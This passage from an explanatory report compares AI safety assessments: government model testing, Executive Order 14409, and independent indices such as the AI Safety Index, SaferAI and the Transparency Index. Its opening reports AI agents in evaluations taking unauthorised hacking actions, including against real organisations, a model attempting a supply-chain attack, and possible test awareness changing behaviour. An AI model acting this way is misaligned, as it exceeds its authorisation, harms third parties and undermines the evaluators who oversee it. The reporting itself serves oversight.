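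The ambiguous reply may have encouraged some of the attacks, but the model still occasionally completed them after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation, is a more difficult problem. GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. UK AISI concluded that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation but did not estimate how often it would happen.

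Government testing can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents run by UK AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and changed the security of its test systems.

### How CAISSI compares models

Testers can examine an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without the company's permission. CAISI (2026), as CAISSI was then called, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance and gave every model it tested the same kind of software tools and comparable computing budgets.

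To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. It treated each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for the same score on harder tasks. It then put ability on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success.

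DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek V4. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The centre's estimate differed mainly because it used different benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but far behind on a private software test (44% against 78%) and a hacking test (32% against 71%). An advantage of private tests is that developers cannot train a model on the questions. The centre also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not select only results that favoured American models, although the set may still have been unbalanced.

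The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* challenged the centre's finding that the gap was widening, citing an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which the gap held fairly steady. It also suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda. The previous year's DeepSeek evaluation had given some grounds for that suspicion, because in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But the evaluation also contained useful safety evidence. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

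### The classified process under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the Trump administration created a separate process, led by security agencies, for models with advanced hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set out three steps, according to the full text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

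1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

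Every step is voluntary for the company. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models.

Developers can't train their models to pass a classified benchmark, and attackers can't learn from it which techniques worry the NSA. But the public can't tell whether the tests are any good or which models the process covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

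The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the threshold is wrong, nobody outside the process has the authority and expertise to catch the mistake. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they also work for the government and do not have the final say.

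The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These organisations have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict what other work they can do, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

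Outside assessors could catch technical errors, though using them would take some extra time and money. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the proposed centres already work for the agencies whose decisions they would review. Published criteria would help more against political pressure, because companies and Congress could check each choice of partner against them.

### What the public can see

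An official confirmed that the Trump administration had finished its voluntary framework by early August 2026 and planned to discuss it with companies at the White House, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The public knows the framework's purpose and the outline in the executive order, but not the threshold or the tests.

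CAISI has also released less information. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told it to remove its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's role.

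Some results have still reached the public through partners. In July UK AISI announced a joint assessment with the American centre. The assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models in hacking ability. Scale AI announced the DualChem results in October. In these cases the public relied on a foreign government and a private company for news of an American agency's work.

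The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. ABC News reported that critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The report does not show that anyone has changed a finding, but if someone did, outsiders would find it hard to notice while the centre was not publishing.

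Frequent changes of leadership make the centre more vulnerable to such pressure. In April, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and was the third director to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

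### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI publishes more, but it depends on companies in another country. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute for testing. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

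Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) attributes this to Politico, which reported that a senior American official described it as standing policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in late August or early September. The institute might still test new models under this policy, but it would have less time to find problems before release, and Washington could effectively decide when testing starts.

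In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all the others. The Indian Express reported that he also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Zero Energy results suggest that OpenAI, at least, continued to share early versions of its models.

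### China's government tools

China's main tool combines self-assessment with registration. Since August 2023, companies whose public-facing generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Unlike the American process, the filing is compulsory. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. The assessment focuses mainly on content, including political content, rather than on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

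Chinese researchers also work on the risks that concern UK AISI and CAISI. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. These recommendations are not Chinese government policy.

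The report also examines how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most had the necessary institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying what companies told them. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

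## How does an independent index arrive at a grade?

Independent graders read what companies publish and score it against a list of criteria. They lack a company's inside knowledge and a government tester's access to unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' safety practices as a whole. SaferAI scores only their safety frameworks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much they disclose about their models.

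### How the AI Safety Index gathers its evidence

For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It considered where each company ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and whether each was still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no top-ten model, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research.

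The institute then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which it divides into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test models before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | How models score on public safety tests |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether the framework turns vague limits into measurable thresholds |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
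| Governance and Accountability | 4 | How well the company's policy protects whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

Most of the evidence came from public sources, such as research papers, news reports and system cards (documents in which companies report their tests of a model). To fill gaps, the institute sent the companies 35 questions on 20 April 2026 about matters they rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Not answering can lower a company's grade because reviewers have less evidence to credit and because one indicator is whether the company answered.

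The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it to seven outside reviewers the same day. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The grading scales described absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A if their practices had been good enough.

The institute did not tell reviewers how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. In governance, for example, one reviewer might care most about a company's written whistleblowing policy and another about how it treats people who speak out. Meta, which received a D+ in that domain, had a reasonable policy, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company and for other attempts to suppress dissent. This freedom lets reviewers discount a good policy that a company undermines in practice, but it also means that two reviewers can grade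 the same evidence differently.

### From domain letters to an overall grade

The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0 and so on, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

Anyone can roughly reconstruct Anthropic's overall score from its six published letter grades. The last column of the table shows what the score would be if the institute left out the domain in that row.

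| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Points | Overall score without this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.60 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 | 2.52 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 2.52 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 | 2.80 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 | 2.46 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 2.40 |

With all six domains, the calculation is:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

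The published score is 2.66. It differs because the institute averages the exact domain scores but rounds each one down to a letter for publication. If three reviewers gave a company a B, a B- and a C+ in one domain, their average would be 2.67, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so the published letter would be a C+. Someone rebuilding the score from that letter would count only 2.3 points, 0.37 too few. For Anthropic, the shortfall averages 0.11 points per domain.

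The overall grades are also rounded down. Anthropic received a C+, although its score of 2.66 is much closer to a B-. For each of the other eight companies, the rebuilt score is also lower than the published one, as expected if letters always round down. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. The C is correct under this rule, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3.

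Existential Safety affects Anthropic's score more than any other domain. Without it, Anthropic's grade would rise to a B-, even after allowing for rounding. Without Information Sharing, its best domain, its score would fall to about 2.4 but its grade would still be a C+. Removing any single domain would leave the top four companies in the same order: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The lower rankings are much less certain. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a gap too small to mean anything. xAI came seventh with 0.65, but on the rebuilt figures it would rise to fifth if the institute left out the Current Harms domain. Reviewers failed xAI in that domain partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

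The averaging also gives some indicators more influence than others, because each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighed indicators equally within a domain, each of the four in Governance and Accountability would count for about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would count for about 1.7%.

### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

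SaferAI covers a narrower subject in more detail. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 scores. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the matter, 25% if it addresses it partially, 50% if it addresses it moderately and 100% if it leaves almost no room for improvement. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

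The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance, so its overall score is:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%

OpenAI came close behind with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each (the median), and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place warrants some caution.

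The frameworks were weakest in these areas:

- **Unknown risks.** No company scored above 10% for looking for dangers outside the categories it already tracks. A company that tests only for help with weapons and hacking could miss a new kind of harm.
- **Learning from attacks on the model.** No company scored above 10% for using what its testers find when they try to make a model misbehave to improve its account of how harm could happen.
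- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it will accept. SaferAI wants a limit that outsiders can understand, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.
- **Independent challenge.** The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit.
- **Loss of control.** Most companies described research they hoped to do on controlling their models, rather than safeguards they would use.

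Anthropic's score of 34% measures how far its framework meets criteria that Stelling and colleagues describe as an aspirational standard, not how much danger the company has removed. They give credit for including a process regardless of its quality, so a company could get credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The study used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the score does not reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

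### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

A "foundation model" is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Exame still treated this third edition of the index as the latest in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

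Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens afterwards. Only ten deal directly with the model's risks and the safeguards built into it. A company can therefore score well by describing its data and energy use even if its models are dangerous, and can score badly despite good safety practices if it keeps them private.

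Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, by searching public documents. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found information on 8 to 17 indicators that the researchers had missed, and missed information on 4 to 16 that they had found. People still had to check the agent's findings because some were irrelevant. The comparison suggests that any index that relies on people searching public documents, including the AI Safety Index, will miss a good deal of information.

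Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could challenge their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by about 10 points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Of the thirteen companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

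The average had been 58 in 2024, but it fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, keeping only nine indicators unchanged and adding 55 new ones. But some companies also became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that the company published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

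The index sometimes leads companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were keeping a promise to protect their model weights. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, 8 now describe such protection, and Wan and colleagues say some of them published the information because of the index.

### Do the indices agree?

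If several indices rank companies in a similar order, the ranking probably does not depend on the quirks of one method. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index. The table ranks them from 1 to 8 in each index.

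| Company | AI Safety Index | Transparency index | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With n companies, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

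This is fairly strong agreement. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match this closely less than 2.5% of the time.

DeepSeek accounts for half of the total because the two indices score different things. DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it builds its models, including its hardware, training time and data size. But it has no safety framework, and it scored zero in the transparency index for monitoring its models after release.

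The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study have only five companies in common. They rank these in the same order, except that SaferAI puts Meta one place above Google DeepMind. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.90. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could cause harm, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The AI Safety Index also considers research, testing and other practices, where Google DeepMind does better than Meta.

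This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. Its reviewers give their own grades, but they could easily miss a passage in a framework that SaferAI overlooked. The overlap is limited to one of the six domains.

SaferAI's study and the transparency index offer a more independent comparison. Six companies appear in both: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Among these six, both put Anthropic first and xAI last, but the other four each differ by two places between the two rankings. The squared differences add up to 16, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.54.

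With so few companies, one change in the rankings can move the result a lot, so the lower figure does not prove that shared evidence created the agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI. On the five companies that all three indices cover, the AI Safety Index agrees equally well with the transparency index and with SaferAI, at 0.90.

All three also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes long, detailed documents has an advantage. The indices are good evidence that Anthropic publishes more about safety than xAI does, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's models are safer.

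### Criticisms and replies

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or a compromise. An A- and a D average to a C+, since (3.7 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.35, just as two C+ grades do. Readers also don't know how many reviewers graded each domain. The institute does publish the evidence it gave the reviewers and some of their comments. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies they work with, but the institute could protect them and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without names. SaferAI is more open and publishes the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 of its scores.

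Outsiders also cannot check many of the claims they grade. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because the companies publish too little about this. News reports and the survey fill some gaps, but the survey answers also come from the companies.

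Another criticism is that graders reward promises rather than actions. This applies most clearly to SaferAI, which scores only a company's framework, so a broken promise does not lower the score. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate companies that don't live up to a well-written framework and underrate companies that act better than their framework suggests. They reply that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did only once. Counting every publication would also favour large companies, which publish more.

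The AI Safety Index deals with this problem better, because Risk Assessment covers tests that companies have run and Current Harms covers how their models behave. But it still gives some credit for signing or endorsing general safety commitments, which is partly why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for Safety Frameworks, although neither had published one.

Mistral, which came last, objects that the index does not suit companies that release open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine open models for themselves. The objection is fair for some safeguards, since a company can't filter answers from a model running on someone else's computer. But it doesn't explain Mistral's low rank, because Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai also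 release open models and all scored higher. Nor does openness prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul. In the transparency index, Mistral scored 18 out of 100 for a model whose weights it had not released. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a republished AFP story.

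The objection about bias is harder to settle. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute's home page lists the index next to public campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One indicator records whether a company supports a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe, which gives credit for a political position rather than a safety practice.

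In its defence, the institute says that reviewers give the grades, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The transparency index, which has a different purpose and different graders, ranks the companies in a similar order. The low grades also don't come only from Existential Safety, the domain where the institute's views probably matter most. Without it, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, Google DeepMind would stay at a C, and no company would get higher than a B-.

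These replies support the ranking more than the grades. A rank correlation compares only the order of companies, so it would be just as high if a stricter panel had marked every company down by a full grade. The best test would be to give the same evidence to a second panel whose members worry less about catastrophic risk. Another organisation could do this without the institute's help, since the institute publishes its grading sheets.

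## Which companies, models and risks does each assessment cover?

Different assessments can cover an AI company based on how much computing power it used, how much it earns, or how much people like its chatbot. The same model often meets some of these criteria but not others.

### Who falls under each assessment

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The EU presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

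The threshold reflects the technology of 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the threshold stays the same, the AI Office will have to divide its attention among more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. But frequent changes would make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to a model they are about to train.

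New York and Illinois use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes later training, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it crosses the threshold. All three states also set a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, including affiliates' revenue. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't need a safety framework, but it must still publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

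The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train with the help of a larger one to gain similar abilities. An amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not mention distilled models.

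These changes made it easier to comply with both states' laws but left gaps. A start-up could spend $1 billion of investors' money on training and avoid the heavier duties because it has little revenue. A distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities without using enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July 2026. It became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

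Under Executive Order 14409, the federal government designates models as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability, so a small distilled model could qualify if its developer chose to take part.

The Future of Life Institute selects companies for its AI Safety Index partly by their position on Arena, where users compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. It used the ranking from 11 April 2026. Arena ranks models by user preference, and the most popular models may not be the most dangerous. The index covers nine companies but not Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model the British and American institutes considered important enough to assess jointly.

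### Two models, seven assessments

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in yearly revenue trains a closed model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese start-up with $200 million in yearly revenue trains another model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations and lets anyone download the weights. Both companies offer their models in Europe and the United States, and both models rank near the top of Arena.

| Assessment | Closed American model | Chinese open-weight model |
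|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Full duties | Not covered: too little computing power |
| New York's RAISE Act | Full duties | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Full duties, including an audit | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on hacking ability and the company's consent | Depends on hacking ability and the company's consent |
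| AI Safety Index | Eligible | Eligible |
| Company framework | The company's own | Only if the start-up has written one |

Releasing the weights does not exempt the Chinese company from the European safety rules. The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

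If the start-up had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the American states would give it the lighter duties of a small frontier developer. If it also belonged to a large group such as Alibaba, it would have the full duties, because the group's revenue would count. An American business that downloaded and adapted the model would probably not take on those duties, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required computing power.

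This leaves a large gap in the state laws. People in California could use the Chinese model for the same harmful purposes as the American one, and could remove its safeguards more easily. The federal testing centre can examine the Chinese model after its release, but by then other people have copies.

### What counts as a systemic or catastrophic risk

The European Commission describes models with systemic risk as those that have very advanced computing capabilities and could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

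Signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must also look for other systemic risks from their models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

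New York and Illinois share California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is much narrower. A frontier model must contribute materially to a single incident above the limit of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
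- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across many small events. If a million people each lost $2,000 to separate AI-assisted scams, the total would be $2 billion, but no single scam would come close to the threshold.

A cyberattack must also take place without human oversight to count, so an attack on a power grid might not count if a criminal closely directed the model through each step, however much damage it did. Company frameworks, by contrast, generally consider how much a model helps human hackers.

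The states also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, including much military use of AI. In New York, a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so even billions in shareholder losses after an incident would not count toward the threshold.

### The risks that each instrument covers

The table compares five instruments. The company column shows how many of twelve frameworks list each risk. These counts come from a survey by Bengio and colleagues, which covered versions from late 2025, and some companies have changed their frameworks since. "Not named" means the instrument does not list the risk, although a company may deal with it under another policy.

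| Risk | Company frameworks | EU Code of Practice | Three state laws | Executive Order 14409 | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm | 11 of 12 | Always assessed | Expert-level help with weapons | Not covered | Dangerous-capability tests and uplift trials |
| Cyberattack | 10 of 12; Anthropic had it under assessment | Always assessed | Only without meaningful human oversight | Covered | Dangerous-capability tests |
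| Loss of control | 6 of 12, under various names | Always assessed | Covered if the model evades control | Not covered | Tests, internal monitoring and long-term plans |
| Automated AI research | 6 of 12 | Not one of the four required risks | Not named, but frameworks must address internal use | Not covered | Reviewers consider whether companies test for it |
| Manipulation | 3 of 12 | Always assessed | Only some fraud and extortion | Not covered | Tests for influence operations |
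| Everyday harms to users | 1 of 12 | Only if systemic | Not covered | Not covered | Safety benchmarks, privacy and serious incidents |
| Military use | Not named | AI systems with only military uses are exempt from the Act | Lawful federal activity excluded | Not covered | One indicator |
| Surveillance and discrimination | Discrimination in 2 of 12; surveillance not named | Through fundamental rights | Not covered | Not covered | Fairness benchmarks; surveillance under military use |
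| Risks not yet identified | Not named, though some companies look for them | Companies must look for other systemic risks | Only the three listed kinds | Not covered | Judged through how companies identify risks |

All five instruments cover at least some cyberattacks, and all except the executive order cover chemical and biological weapons. There is less agreement on automated AI research. It is one of the main concerns of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but six frameworks, including Meta's and xAI's, do not list it.

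Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, covers the most everyday harms. Its framework includes child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code and illegal discrimination, but does not list biological weapons. This choice may make sense for its customers, but it means that two documents with the same label can cover almost entirely different dangers.

Bengio and colleagues also found that companies differ in how often they test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether their possible responses include deleting a model's weights or only pausing its development. The frameworks do not fully match international standards for risk management. The survey concludes that they are the most detailed voluntary system in use, but that their effectiveness is uncertain.

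UK AISI's work on fraud and child sexual abuse, and China's compulsory content assessment, cover some of the everyday harms that American law on frontier AI omits.

### Why companies and the US government keep the scope narrow

Companies mainly defend their narrow scope by pointing to the severity of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that frameworks suit risks with four features:

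1. The model adds danger beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines.
2. The harm could be severe and widespread.
3. There is a credible path from the model to the harm.
4. The harm could happen suddenly or be irreversible.

The forum says companies can reserve their frameworks for dangers that might justify stopping development, and manage other risks with their ordinary policies. It compares this with Britain's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It also argues that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how they see other harms from AI.

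Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can check before release whether a model helps novices with the steps of making a weapon, but not whether students who use a chatbot for three years will become worse at thinking for themselves. *Astra: AI Safety, Trust, & Risk Assessment* (2026), a safety framework unrelated to OpenAI's model of the same name, leaves out cognitive decline, disruption to jobs and digital addiction. It describes these risks as ill-defined and impossible to solve through technical work alone, yet ranks them among the most existential threats from AI.

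Such harms are hard to measure, which is a good reason not to make a model's release depend on measuring them but a weaker reason to leave them out of assessments altogether. Researchers can still follow students or workers over several years, and companies can respond to what they find.

The US government's main reason for focusing on hacking is national security. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, concentrates on protecting computer systems and keeping American technology from adversaries. It also rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Hacking suits a classified process because security agencies know about weaknesses and attack methods they cannot share. But national security does not fully explain the focus on hacking, since biological weapons threaten it too. The Commerce Department's testing centre covers those weapons separately, so a model that is dangerous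 only in biology would not become a "covered frontier model".

### What critics say is missing

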